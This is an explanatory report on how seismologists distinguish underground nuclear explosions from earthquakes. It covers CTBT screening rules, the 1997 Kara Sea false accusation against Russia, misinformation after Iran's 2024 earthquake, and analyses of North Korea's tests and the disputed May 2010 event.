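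The correlator detected 97 per cent of signals from a shallow 1.7-ton explosion in ordinary noise, but only 37 per cent when earthquake waves overlapped them. The Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* reports that repeating earthquakes also masked one another, reducing their detection rate from 92 to 16 per cent.

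The effect could be worse for a network that needs detections from three stations to publish an event. If each station had an independent 97 per cent chance of detecting the explosion, all three would detect it 91 per cent of the time. At 37 per cent each, the chance drops to 5 per cent. This example is deliberately harsh, because an earthquake will rarely interfere equally at three distant stations.

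The experiment used one array, one region and an explosion about 300 times smaller than the 500 tonnes that the treaty organisation says its network can detect. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the masking as possible at a small range, and notes that few data sets contain both explosions and natural earthquakes. The percentages should not be applied to a kiloton test recorded across the world, but they show that a detection rate measured in quiet conditions can be far too high.

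A tester could prepare a device in an active region and wait for a large earthquake and its aftershocks to hide the explosion. Long aftershock sequences also strain the people who review the data. Some aftershocks of the great Sumatra earthquake of December 2004 were still awaiting analysis, and so missing from the list for 2005, when Villagrán and colleagues compiled their statistics two decades later.

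### How the centre screens out natural events

Screening starts automatically as soon as the centre releases the reviewed bulletin. The program calculates up to three scores for each event, for its depth, its Ms compared with its mb, and its underwater sound. It then applies these rules in order:

1. If mb is below 3.5, the event is "not considered".
2. If the program could not calculate any score, the event has "insufficient data".
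3. If at least one score is positive, the event is "screened out".
4. Any other event is "not screened out".

One positive score is enough to remove an event, even if the other tests are inconclusive. The program must therefore give a positive score only when the evidence is very strong.

The depth test removes events that were too deep to be explosions. Jepsen and Spiliopoulos, in *Use of Depth Phases in Event Screening*, set out the rule that an expert group recommended in May 1999. The program screens out an event if

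D − 2σ > 10 km, where σ² = s² + k²

Here D is the estimated depth, s is its calculated uncertainty, and k is an extra allowance for errors that s does not capture. Subtracting 2σ requires 97.5 per cent confidence that the event was deeper than 10 km. The allowance k is normally 20 km but falls to zero if certain reflected waves confirm the depth.

Suppose the estimated depth is 60 km and s is 15 km. With the 20 km allowance, σ is 25 km and D − 2σ is exactly 10 km, so the event narrowly stays on the list. If reflected waves confirm the depth, σ is 15 km, D − 2σ is 30 km, and the event comes off the list. Without that confirmation, no event with an estimated depth of 50 km or less can pass the test.

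The reflected waves bounce off the ground surface above the source, and the later they arrive after the direct P wave, the deeper the source. The 1999 rules require at least three clear reflections, and the delay must grow by at least 1.5 seconds between nearby and distant stations. This increase is required to guard against someone firing two explosions a few seconds apart so that the second looks like a reflection of the first, because the delay between them would be about the same at every station.

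Analysts can still mistake other waves for reflections. For an earthquake near Vanuatu on 27 April 1997, they marked eight reflections too late in the recording and calculated a depth of 82 km, while an American catalogue gave 42 km. The error did no harm in this case, since nobody could have put a bomb at either depth, but the event had met the validation rules in force before 1999.

Fisk, Conrad and Jepsen, in *Development of Improved Capabilities for Depth Determination*, tested the newer rules on 5,412 events above mb 3.5 from the second half of 1999. Depth alone screened out about 20 per cent of them, and only 2 per cent had reflections that met all the requirements. They also compared 1,086 depth estimates made without reflections with those in the American catalogue. Only three of the centre's estimates were significantly too deep, fewer than the 27 or so that a 97.5 per cent confidence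 level would have allowed. The rules had screened out none of the events that the American catalogue placed shallower than 10 km.

The comparison of Ms with mb is the centre's most effective test, according to Coyne and colleagues. For each station the centre calculates

Ms = log(A/T) + B(Δ)

B(Δ) = ⅓ log Δ + ½ log(sin Δ) + 0.0046Δ + 2.370

where A is the largest surface-wave movement in nanometres, T is its period (18 to 22 seconds), and Δ is the distance in degrees around the Earth. At 60 degrees, a 20-second wave that moves the ground by 100 nanometres, or a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, gives an Ms of about 3.9. The program screens out an event if its Ms is too high for an explosion of the same mb, after allowing for uncertainty in the measurements.

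The centre measures mb from the first few seconds of the P wave, in a narrow frequency band. This method suits explosions but underestimates large earthquakes. The centre gave the 2004 Sumatra earthquake an mb of 5.7, while the US earthquake centre gave it 7.2. The underestimate should make large earthquakes easier to screen out, because their surface waves look even stronger relative to a low mb.

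Mistaking an explosion for an earthquake would be more dangerous, and this could happen if the explosion produced unusually strong surface waves. *Towards a physical understanding of the mb:Ms Event Screening Criterion* (2015) noted that North Korea's first three tests had higher Ms values than other explosions of similar mb, and that seismologists still did not fully understand why the method works.

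For events at sea, the program checks for the clear sound that an underwater explosion would send to the network's hydrophones. An offshore event without that sound is unlikely to be an underwater test. Islands and continents can block the sound, so its absence is evidence only if the path to the hydrophone is open. The program also has to check whether the whole area of uncertainty around the event's location is offshore.

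A fourth score, for the ratio of P waves to S waves, remains in the database but does not affect the result. A technical working group of the treaty's member states decided not to use it because it increased the chance of screening out an explosion. Villagrán and colleagues call such an error a "false positive" because the screening program is looking for natural events, though a government trying to catch a secret test would consider it a missed explosion.

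Each test added to this system gives an explosion another chance to be wrongly removed. Suppose an explosion lay exactly at the limit of every test, and each test had an independent 2.5 per cent chance of removing it. Three tests would remove it 7.3 per cent of the time, and four would remove it 9.6 per cent of the time.

Researchers had tried an early version of the criteria, including the P and S comparison, at the prototype centre that preceded the one in Vienna. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* (2000) describes a trial on more than 30,000 events above mb 3.5 from 1996 and 1997, including two Chinese nuclear tests at Lop Nor. The researchers also applied the criteria to 45 older explosions in Nevada and 48 at Semipalatinsk, the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan.

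With over 30,000 events, such a trial can measure precisely how many earthquakes the criteria remove. It measures the risk of removing an explosion much less precisely, because only 95 of the events were explosions. Even if the criteria removed none of the 95, that would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that they wrongly remove fewer than about 3 per cent of similar explosions. Almost all of the 95 came from two well-studied sites, and Ericsson's results from 1971 give good reason to doubt that error rates measured there apply to new sites.

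### What "not screened out" means

Villagrán and colleagues used data from 2012 to 2024 to estimate how the centre's reviewed events normally divide among the four categories. The last column applies their percentages to a year with 35,000 events, close to the recent average.

| Category | Share | Events a year |
|---|---|---|
| Screened out | 32% | 11,200 |
| Not considered (mb below 3.5) | 35% | 12,250 |
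| Insufficient data | 19% | 6,650 |
| Not screened out | 14% | 4,900 |

An event that is "not screened out" had at least one score, but none was positive. It may have been a shallow earthquake with an uncertain depth, a mining blast or an earthquake with weak surface waves. In 2024, a year without any announced nuclear test, about 5,000 events fell into this category. The category's share of all events rose from 3.9 per cent in 2009 to 14.0 per cent in 2012, although the number of nuclear tests did not rise. The size of the category depends on the available data and the screening rules, so it is useless as a count of suspected explosions.

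Screening works much better for large events. Just above the magnitude floor, it removes about 45 per cent of events, and another 38 per cent have insufficient data. Above magnitude 6, it removes about 95 per cent.

The centre also does not screen events below magnitude 3.5, which matter most if someone is trying to hide a test. If the network detected a decoupled one-kiloton explosion at all, the program would mark it "not considered", whatever its waves looked like. A government would have to examine the recordings itself or ask specialists to do so.

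The screened bulletin leaves out only the "screened out" events and still contains about 68 per cent of the events in the full reviewed bulletin. It has 15 subscriptions, compared with 117 for the full bulletin. The centre's training courses for national analysts do not cover screening categories. Villagrán and colleagues consider this a mistake because screening is so important for verification.

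### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose the centre used a classifier to label each event as an earthquake or an explosion, instead of only removing natural events. The classifier examines 10,000 earthquakes a year, mislabels one in 1,000 as an explosion, and correctly identifies every real test. The table shows what would happen over ten years.

| | One test a year | One test a decade |
|---|---|---|
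| Correct alarms | 10 | 1 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 91% | 99% |

With one test a year, 10 out of every 11 alarms are false. With one a decade, the figure rises to 100 out of 101 because the base rate is lower, even though the classifier is equally accurate. If the classifier identified just half of the real tests, about 95 per cent of alarms would be false with one test a year and about 99.5 per cent with one a decade.

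For half of the alarms to be genuine, the classifier could mislabel at most one earthquake in 10,000 if there were one test a year, or one in 100,000 if there were one a decade. By the same calculation as for Ericsson's data, proving that the false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 460,000 earthquakes in a row without a false alarm, which is 46 years of records.

A second check can help much more quickly. If it dismisses 99 per cent of false alarms and keeps every genuine one, the 100 false alarms per decade fall to one. With one test a year, 10 of the 11 alarms left each decade are genuine. With one test a decade, half of the remaining alarms are genuine.

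This works only if the second check does not make the same mistakes as the first. Two seismic measurements from the same stations may both fail for an unusual earthquake. Radioactive particles and gases are better independent evidence, because some of them can come only from nuclear fission, and specialists can distinguish a bomb's products from those of a power plant. But a deep, well-sealed explosion may release nothing that reaches a sampling station, so detecting no radioactivity does not show that an alarm was false.

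### Governments judge the evidence

The treaty leaves the final judgement about any event to its member states. The centre sends them data as well as automatic and human analysis, as the Arms Control Association's *Building Up the Regime for Verifying the CTBT* explains. A government can compare these with its own seismic readings, satellite images and intelligence, and may reach a different conclusion from other governments.

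The treaty also provides for on-site inspections, which could look for evidence that distant sensors cannot detect. An inspection would need approval from at least 30 of the 51 members of the organisation's Executive Council. This is a compromise between the two positions of 1958, since a suspicious event does not automatically lead to an inspection and no single country can veto one. Until the treaty enters into force, inspections cannot begin, and a government with doubts about an event has to rely on evidence gathered from a distance or on the cooperation of the country it suspects.

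## The Kara Sea earthquake of August 1997

On 16 August 1997, less than a year after Russia signed the test-ban treaty, a small tremor occurred near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons until 1990. American officials suspected a secret test and protested to Moscow. Within days, seismologists located the tremor under the Kara Sea, at least 100 km from the test site. The US government did not announce until 4 November that it was almost certainly not nuclear.

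### From tremor to accusation

American intelligence agencies were already watching the site. Satellite photographs showed test equipment going into the ground and cables running from the holes to nearby buildings. *U.S. Officials Acted Hastily In Nuclear Test Accusation* (Smith, 1997) quotes an intelligence analyst who called the activity on 14 and 16 August "a dead ringer" for earlier test shots. On 14 August the US Air Force sent a plane with radiation detectors downwind of the site and found no trace of an explosion.

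The tremor came at 02:11 GMT on Saturday, 16 August. About an hour later, software at the prototype data centre in Virginia placed it at sea. The Air Force passed the data to the CIA on 18 August, and about ten specialists from several agencies held an emergency meeting. They discarded the signals from Russia and Sweden because they thought the sensors there were not properly calibrated. They decided the event was probably at sea but could have been at the test site.

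The alert that reached policymakers left out this doubt. It placed the event at the test site and gave the coordinates of an old Russian nuclear test, a mistake that intelligence officials could not explain to Smith. Officials from several agencies met on 20 August and ordered an effort to get an explanation from Moscow. The State Department summoned the Russian ambassador, and American diplomats also protested in Moscow.

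On 21 August Frode Ringdal, the director of Norway's seismological centre NORSAR, faxed the Pentagon that the event was "quite confidently located offshore". According to *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating* (Sykes, 1997), the Pentagon had had the fax for a week when the *Washington Times* ran the headline "Russia suspected of nuclear testing" on 28 August. The newspaper quoted a Pentagon official describing a seismic event "with explosive characteristics" near the Russian test range. Russia denied carrying out a test and said the event was an earthquake.

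The article gave technical reasons for suspicion, and Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, found them all weak. The official had described the waves as "very sharp", but earthquakes also send out sharp waves in some directions. The article treated a depth of zero as evidence against an earthquake, but analysts had fixed the depth at zero because they could not calculate it.

The article's estimate of 100 to 1,000 tons of TNT was also too high. Small events are often detectable only at stations that record unusually strong waves, so averaging those stations' readings overstates the magnitude. Sykes corrected for this and reduced the magnitude from the data centre's 3.9 to 3.25. Even if the event had been an underground nuclear test, its yield would have been only about 50 tons.

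A classified Air Force study of 4 September placed the event about 130 km southeast of the test site and identified it as a probable earthquake. In early September, the CIA's committee also accepted that the event was at sea and unrelated to the activity on land. But on 17 October, Robert Bell of the National Security Council told Smith that it was "more likely than not explosive in nature".

### Finding the distance from P and S waves

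The delay between the P and S waves gives the distance to the source. If the waves travel at speeds vP and vS, a source at distance d produces

delay = d/vS − d/vP

which gives

d = delay × (vP × vS) / (vP − vS)

At rounded speeds of 8 km per second for P waves and 4.5 km per second for S waves, each second between their arrivals corresponds to about 10.3 km of distance from the source. The nearest station, Amderma in northern Russia, recorded the P wave at 02:11:48.5 and the S wave 32.65 seconds later, which gives a distance of 336 km. Schweitzer and Kennett (2002), in *Comparison of location procedures*, used 23 stations and more realistic wave speeds and calculated about 324 km.

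The Amderma data took weeks to reach Norway's Russian partners, but recordings from other stations had already provided the answer. Richards and Kim (1997), in *Testing the nuclear test-ban treaty*, compared the tremor with a 1990 nuclear test, using recordings of both events from Kevo in northern Finland. The tremor's delay was about eight seconds longer, so it was about 80 km farther from Kevo than the test had been. Such a comparison is more reliable than a single distance, because a 5 per cent error in the assumed wave speeds would change the total distance of about 1,100 km by 55 km, but the 80 km difference by only 4 km.

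One station gives the distance to a source but not its direction, so the source could lie anywhere on a circle around the station. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* (1997), a Los Alamos study, combined data from Kevo and a station on Spitsbergen to place the tremor beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 km southeast of the test site. NORSAR and a Russian seismological centre on the Kola Peninsula had independently analysed the arrival times and reached the same conclusion.

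The estimated position depended on the assumed wave speeds. Schweitzer and Kennett found that switching from global models of the Earth to regional ones moved it by about 20 km. They also warned that the margins of error published by data centres can be too small. But a 20 km error is too small to place the event at a test site 130 km away.

### Why explosions have a high P/S ratio

The location ruled out the test site but not an explosion at sea. Richards and Kim, however, thought a nuclear test in 400 metres of water was not credible without other evidence, such as underwater sound or a huge drilling operation. Seismologists also measured the P/S ratio, which is the amplitude of the P waves divided by that of the S waves at the same station and in the same frequency range.

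Earthquakes produce mostly S waves, while an ideal explosion would produce none. Real explosions produce some, partly because P waves can turn into S waves when they hit the ground surface or a boundary between rock layers. Surface waves that scatter near the source may add more. *Forensic Seismology and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Bowers and Selby, 2009) explains that the method is empirical, because seismologists do not fully understand how underground explosions generate seismic waves.

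High frequencies usually separate explosions from earthquakes best. *Seismic discrimination of controlled explosions and earthquakes*, a study at Mount St Helens in Washington state, found that the S waves from explosions became weaker relative to the P waves as the frequency rose. Using the ratio between the two at 10 to 18 hertz (Hz), the study correctly identified at least 98 per cent of explosions and mislabelled at most 6.3 per cent of earthquakes. Its stations were close to the sources. For distances up to about 2,000 km, Kim, Fisk and Bottone recommend frequencies above 3 to 4 Hz in *Analysis of Regional Seismic Data for Underground Explosions*.

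However, high-frequency waves also fade fastest, and S waves fade more than P waves. Suppose both lose 0.3 per cent of their amplitude with each wavelength they travel. At 6 Hz and the speeds used above, a 1,000 km path is 750 wavelengths long for P waves but about 1,330 for S waves, whose slower speed gives them shorter wavelengths. This difference alone would multiply the P/S ratio by nearly six, enough to make a distant earthquake look like an explosion.

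Local geology can affect the P/S ratio just as much. When the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion on the Kola Peninsula in 1972, two groups of NORSAR sensors less than 30 km apart recorded ratios that differed by a factor of four. Analysts therefore correct for distance, average measurements from several stations and calibrate the method with known earthquakes and explosions from the same region.

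The best station for such a comparison was ARCESS, an array in northern Norway that had recorded earlier Soviet tests at high frequencies, but it was undergoing repairs after a power surge. At nearby Kevo, which had also recorded earlier tests, Richards and Kim found that the August tremor had a clearly lower P/S ratio than the nuclear explosions. The tremor's waves had travelled slightly farther than those from the explosions, which should, if anything, have raised the ratio. In the Los Alamos study, the tremor's ratio above 4 Hz fell among those of regional earthquakes and well apart from those of nuclear explosions.

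### Did the seismic data prove it was an earthquake?

Richards and Kim thought the event was an earthquake. Besides the location and the P/S ratio, they noted that the waves resembled those of a nearby event in 1986, which *The seismic disturbance on 1986 August 1 near Novaya Zemlya* (Marshall, Stewart and Lilwall, 1989) had identified as an earthquake 24 km deep. Four hours after the 1997 event, a second tremor, of magnitude 2.6, came from the same place. Earthquakes often have aftershocks, while a small nuclear explosion at Novaya Zemlya would not be expected to produce detectable ones.

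The Norwegian researchers Ringdal, Kværna and colleagues (1997) were more cautious in *The seismic event near Novaya Zemlya on 16 August 1997*. They agreed about the location, which they thought suggested an earthquake, but considered the P/S ratio inconclusive. They could not find any surface waves either, so they could not compare Ms with mb, the most effective test in the Vienna centre's routine screening.

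*Seismic monitoring of the Barents/Kara sea region* (Ringdal et al., 1998) set out the main objection. At 1 to 3 Hz, the P/S ratios of Novaya Zemlya explosions recorded at NORSAR increased with the size of the explosion. The 1990 test used for comparison at Kevo had a magnitude of 5.6, while the tremor's was about 3.5, so the tremor's low ratio might mean only that it was small. Ringdal and colleagues had no evidence that the tremor was an explosion, but they considered its cause unresolved.

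Kim and colleagues later checked this objection by fitting a line to log(P/S) against magnitude at several frequencies for 15 of the Novaya Zemlya tests. The last column shows the result of applying their slopes to the gap of 2.1 magnitude units between the 1990 test and the tremor.

| Frequency | Change in log(P/S) per magnitude unit | Ratio of the larger explosion relative to the smaller |
|---|---|---|
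| 2 Hz | 0.37 | 6 times higher |
| 3 Hz | 0.23 | 3 times higher |
| 4 Hz | 0.04 | 1.2 times higher |

The objection is serious at 2 Hz but weak at 4 Hz, where the Los Alamos comparison begins. The slopes also depended heavily on the two smallest tests, and Kim and colleagues found no clear effect of size among Chinese tests. However, NORSAR is too far from Novaya Zemlya to record useful S waves at higher frequencies, so its data could not settle the question at those frequencies. By 2002 Ringdal, Kremenetskaya and Asming thought the ratio at 6 to 8 Hz "shows promise" for small events but still needed extensive regional calibration (*Observed Characteristics of Regional Seismic Phases and Implications for P/S Discrimination*).

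The event's depth eventually provided stronger evidence. Schweitzer and Kennett needed both the P and S arrivals from Amderma to calculate it, and concluded that the tremor was more than 10 km deep. The recordings also lacked the repeated pulses that a gas bubble produces as it expands and collapses after an underwater explosion. In the journal version, they called the event most likely an earthquake at a depth of 10 to 30 km (Schweitzer and Kennett, 2007), although Schweitzer had been one of the six who considered it unresolved in 1998.

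The CIA's outside panel did not have this later work when it judged the case. The agency's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), issued on 4 November, accepted that the tremor was almost certainly neither a nuclear explosion nor connected with the Russian activity at the test site, but added that experts could not say with certainty from the seismic data whether it was an explosion or an earthquake. One of the panel's four members, the seismologist Eugene Herrin, had told Smith in October that the event was unambiguously an earthquake.

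The panel's caution about the seismic data was defensible, since Norway's experts shared it. But doubt about whether the event was an earthquake did not support the original accusation of a nuclear test. Everyone who had carefully located the tremor agreed that it was far from the test site, and the CIA had found no radioactivity, underwater blast sounds or signs of drilling.

### How suspicion shaped the analysis

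The activity on Novaya Zemlya made analysts expect a nuclear test, and a tremor two days after the first alarming photographs seemed to confirm it. But the activity was poor evidence even of a nuclear explosion at the site. It had looked just as suspicious on 14 August, when the Air Force found nothing. Russia said it was carrying out experiments without nuclear fission. The United States also carried out "subcritical" experiments in 1997, in which conventional explosives blow apart nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The treaty allows these experiments, and preparations for them probably look much like those for a real test.

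The tremor came at 11 minutes past the hour, but officials thought it had occurred close to 5 a.m. at the site. This seemed to be another coincidence, because earlier Soviet tests were punctual. Of the 17 tests listed by Kim and colleagues, 16 took place within ten seconds of a multiple of five minutes.

Discarding the data from Norilsk, in Siberia, made the mistake harder to correct. Of the five stations that had supplied the first signals, Norilsk was the only one east of the tremor. The remaining readings all came from the west, so they constrained the location less well. The analysts may have had good technical reasons to distrust the station, but without its data they could no longer rule out the location they already suspected.

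Officials also demanded stronger evidence to call the event an earthquake than they had demanded to call it an explosion. One intelligence official told Smith that the CIA was reluctant to call it an earthquake because the agency had little data on earlier earthquakes in the area and wanted "positive evidence". The first alert, issued after two days and based on partial data, had reported a nuclear test.

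Earthquakes are so rare around Novaya Zemlya that almost any tremor there attracts attention. Sykes counted five small earthquakes there since 1986 and found that US defence officials had treated four of them as suspicious or ambiguous. The smallest, in January 1996, had a magnitude of 2.4 and was more than 200 km from the test site, but it also led to press reports of a secret test, again supported by activity at the site. More sensitive networks will detect more tremors of this size, so suspicions could become more common even if nobody tests a weapon.

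Sykes believed that officials who opposed the treaty had leaked the story to discredit it. The timing fits, since President Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate on 23 September, but Sykes had only circumstantial evidence of a motive. Haste and the wrong coordinates are enough to explain the first alert, but not why the press received the same interpretation a week after Ringdal's fax, or why the Pentagon withdrew permission for the data centre's director to present his analysis at a scientific meeting in September.

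The CIA defended its speed by pointing out that policymakers expected a quick answer, which had to depend on existing intelligence. That could justify a provisional warning inside the government, but officials did not need to accuse Russia so soon. Ringdal's fax arrived one day after the meeting that ordered the diplomatic effort. Officials took 11 weeks to withdraw the accusation publicly, and even then they did not call the event an earthquake.

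### The Iranian earthquake of October 2024

On 5 October 2024, an earthquake of magnitude 4.5 struck Iran's Semnan province while many people expected Israel to attack Iran. *The propagation of seismic waves, misinformation, and disinformation* (Fernando, Maguire and colleagues, 2025) traced the first online claim of a nuclear test to a post 23 minutes after the earthquake. Within a day, people were sharing a seismogram from Armenia as proof, but it showed a different, local tremor from about seven hours earlier.

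Fernando and colleagues used surface waves recorded at 22 stations to work out how the rock had moved. They found that one block had been pushed up over another along a gently sloping fault, as they would expect where tectonic plates converge. The median P/S ratio was 1.17, high for an earthquake but within the known range. Other earthquakes in the area also had high and variable ratios, so an analyst who used a threshold from elsewhere without calibrating it for the region could have become suspicious for no good reason.

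As in 1997, people mistook a default depth for a measurement. Earthquake agencies had listed 10 km because they could not calculate the real depth. Some people thought 10 km was too shallow for an earthquake, while others took it as a sign of a highly sophisticated weapons programme. Fernando and colleagues suggested that agencies write "unconstrained (fixed at 10 km)" instead.

At 19:36 GMT, 21 minutes after the Iranian earthquake, an automated system at the European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre falsely reported a possible earthquake near Tel Aviv. The system looks for sudden increases in online activity about earthquakes, which can reveal a real one before seismic data arrive. Fernando and colleagues think that worried Israelis searching for news about Iran triggered the alert. Some users treated it as evidence of an exchange of attacks. The centre had labelled the alert as unverified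 and corrected it after 15 minutes, but the alert received more than 140,000 views and the correction fewer than 20,000.

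## North Korea's nuclear tests and the earthquakes that followed them

North Korea carried out six declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, all at Punggye-ri, a site under Mount Mantap in the north-east of the country. The International Monitoring System detected all six. Because the government announced the tests, seismologists knew these events were explosions and could use them to check whether their methods for telling explosions from earthquakes worked at a new site.

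Two other problems at the site have proved much harder. In May 2010 a tremor of about magnitude 1.5 occurred nearby, and seismologists have published opposite conclusions about its cause. Earthquakes, which used to be rare there, have also become common since the largest test, in 2017.

### How the standard test performed

The magnitudes in the table come from the data centre in Vienna, as listed by Kitov and Rozhkov (2017), in *Discrimination of the DPRK underground explosions and their aftershocks*. The first yield column applies a formula that Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing*, used for the site:

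mb = 4.25 + 0.75 log W

where W is the yield in kilotons. The last column gives published estimates. The seismologists Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen made those for the first three tests, in a paper partly reproduced by Richards (2015), in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*. For 2017, State of the Planet, a Columbia University news site, gives 250 kilotons, while Phelan (2026), in *North Korea’s Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*, gives a range of roughly 100 to 250.

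| Date | mb | Ms | mb − Ms | Yield from mb (kt) | Published yield (kt) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | none listed | – | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 3.56 | 0.95 | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 3.95 | 0.97 | 7.8 | 12.2 |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.82 | 3.92 | 0.90 | 5.8 | – |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.09 | 4.17 | 0.92 | 13 | – |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 4.91 | 1.16 | 270 | 100–250 |

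Detection got easier as the bombs and the network grew. The centre used 22 signals to locate the 2006 test and 189 to locate the one in 2017. The yields are much less certain. The two estimates for 2009 differ by a factor of three, partly because the reported magnitudes differ. *M 4.7 Nuclear Explosion*, the US Geological Survey's entry for that test, gives an mb of 4.7, which the formula converts to 4 kilotons instead of 2.2.

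The comparison of surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with body-wave magnitude (mb), which the Vienna centre uses to screen out events with strong surface waves, worked less well than its reputation suggests. The centre lists no Ms for the 2006 test, so the comparison could not be made. The early tests also produced unusually strong surface waves, which put them close to the earthquakes on this measure. In 2012 the British seismologists Neil Selby, Peter Marshall and David Bowers proposed a revised screening line.

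A simplified rule shows the drawback of such a revision. Suppose the program screened out every event whose Ms was less than 0.93 below its mb. It would discard both 2016 tests and keep the 2009 test by only 0.02. Lowering the limit to 0.80 would keep all five tests by at least 0.1, but it would also keep every earthquake with a gap between 0.80 and 0.93. The real rule also allows for measurement uncertainty but involves the same trade-off.

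Seismologists had other evidence besides this comparison. Ford, Dreger and Walter (2010), in *Source Analysis of the Memorial Day Explosion, Kimchaek, North Korea*, modelled the complete long-period waves from the 2009 test. No earthquake source fitted the recordings, and in the best fit about 60 per cent of the source was explosive. Even so, the Geological Survey said it could not positively identify the event as a nuclear test. Seismic waves can show that there was an explosion, but a large enough chemical explosion would produce much the same waves.

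### Explosions compared with their own aftershocks

Kitov and Rozhkov measured P/S ratios for the six tests and for six small events that followed the last two tests. Routine processing found only two of the small events. Software found three more by matching recordings against those of earlier tests, and analysts confirmed them. These three could not enter the centre's bulletin because each had signals from only two primary stations. The software found the smallest event, of magnitude 2.4, only when it matched recordings against those of the other aftershocks.

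The recordings came from four stations about 370 to 440 km away: the arrays USRK in Russia and KSRS in South Korea, and the single stations MDJ in China and SEHB in South Korea. Three stations had data for five of the tests and all six aftershocks. The table gives the range of P/S ratios at each of these three, in the lowest and highest frequency bands. The highest band was 6 to 10 Hz at KSRS and 6 to 12 Hz at the other two.

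| Station | Explosions, 1–2 Hz | Aftershocks, 1–2 Hz | Explosions, highest band | Aftershocks, highest band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSRS | 0.53–0.97 | 0.29–1.00 | 2.25–2.82 | 0.43–0.89 |
| USRK | 0.81–1.81 | 0.29–0.76 | 3.04–3.87 | 0.57–1.30 |
| MDJ | 0.56–1.03 | 0.34–0.94 | 1.18–3.72 | 0.71–1.13 |

At low frequencies, the ratios for the tests and the aftershocks overlap at two of the three stations. At high frequencies they separate at all three, but only just at MDJ, where the January 2016 test had a ratio of 1.18 and the most explosion-like aftershock had 1.13. The other four tests all exceeded 3.2 there. An analyst using only MDJ could easily have mistaken the January 2016 test, a declared nuclear test, for an aftershock.

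To combine the stations, Kitov and Rozhkov used the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an event lies from the average of a group, allowing for how much the group's members normally vary:

D² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the event's ratios at the three stations, m is the group's averages, and S measures how much the ratios vary and how closely they rise and fall together. With a single station, D² is the square of the number of standard deviations between the event and the average. At KSRS in the highest band, the explosions average 2.48 with a standard deviation of 0.29, and the aftershocks average 0.67. The average aftershock is therefore (2.48 − 0.67) / 0.29 ≈ 6.2 standard deviations from the explosion average, which gives a D² of about 39.

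Kitov and Rozhkov treated an event as foreign to a group if its D² was above 16.2, which only one genuine member in 1,000 should exceed. The method failed in the lowest two frequency bands, because every aftershock had a D² within 16.2 of the explosions in at least one of those bands. Above 4 Hz, every aftershock had a D² of more than 100, and in the highest band the values were all above 21,000. Kitov and Rozhkov called the probability of confusing the two groups negligible.

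They also warned that both groups were small, which matters more than the huge distances suggest. The cutoff of 16.2 assumes that analysts know the group's true average and spread. Here both must be estimated from three stations' readings of only five explosions, and the standard correction for this raises the cutoff to about 7,200. All six aftershocks still exceed that in the highest band, but at 4 to 8 Hz the nearest one, at a little over 620, falls short. The finding that no explosion was an outlier in its own group is even weaker evidence, because when five events define the average and spread, none of them can have a D² above 3.2, however odd its readings are.

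The most important limit is that Kitov and Rozhkov compared the explosions only with aftershocks of the tests. They wrote that their results "cannot be directly extrapolated" to ordinary earthquakes in the same area, some of which may look much more like the explosions. The aftershocks are unusually uniform because they are shallow, weak and close together. A classifier that separates them perfectly from explosions could still misclassify the next natural earthquake 20 km away.

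### The alleged test of May 2010

The claim that North Korea carried out a secret nuclear test in 2010 began with air samples. Between 13 and 23 May that year, four stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected radioactive xenon or its decay products. At Geojin in South Korea, the air held about four times as much xenon-135 as xenon-133. Xenon-135 has a half-life of about nine hours, compared with about five days for xenon-133, so this mixture suggested very recent fission.

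Lars-Erik De Geer, a Swedish radiochemist, published the claim in 2012. He argued that the barium-140 collected by the station on Okinawa could only have come from a sudden nuclear event, and he estimated a yield of 50 to 200 tons. He first proposed two explosions, one in mid-April and one around 11 May, but no seismic network had reported either.

Schaff, Kim and Richards looked for signs of explosions in the records of MDJ, a seismic station about 370 km from North Korea's test site. They compared five days of data with MDJ's recordings of the 2006 and 2009 tests and found no match. They concluded that no explosion above about a ton, packed tightly in rock, had occurred near the site on those days. This limit was plausible because MDJ had clearly recorded several chemical explosions of one or two tons in 1998. But a conventional detector found only five of the ten shots from that experiment,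 so the low limit depended on having recordings of earlier tests to match. Richards told State of the Planet (2012) that a false alarm "could start a war."

Zhang and Wen then searched two months of data from seven Chinese stations within 200 km of the site. In 2015 they reported a tremor at 00:08:45 GMT on 12 May 2010, about nine minutes after the end of the period that Schaff and colleagues had searched. They placed it less than a kilometre from the 2009 test and identified it as a nuclear explosion of 2.9 ± 0.8 tons. They based the identification on P/S ratios at one borehole station, SMT, where the tremor's ratios differed from those of three earthquakes at frequencies above 5 Hz and resembled those of the 2009 and 2013 tests.

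At first the Columbia University group seemed to agree. In an early conference abstract, Richards reported "some confirming evidence of an explosive event" in openly available data. Won-Young Kim compared the tremor with a larger set of earthquakes and explosions, and by October 2015 Richards was presenting it as an earthquake. Kim, Richards and colleagues published the full analysis in 2017 as *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*.

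They trained a classifier on MDJ's recordings of 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions. Three of the explosions were nuclear tests and the rest were chemical. The classifier adds up the logarithms of the P/S ratio at 6, 7, 8 and 9 Hz, with a different weight for each:

D = −4.33 + 14.43 r₆ − 16.77 r₇ − 12.04 r₈ + 45.91 r₉

A score above zero means an explosion, and a score below zero means an earthquake. If the P/S ratio were the same at all four frequencies, the decision threshold would be a ratio of about 1.4. In practice, the score depends mostly on the ratio at 9 Hz. Nearly doubling that ratio alone would move an average earthquake to the threshold.

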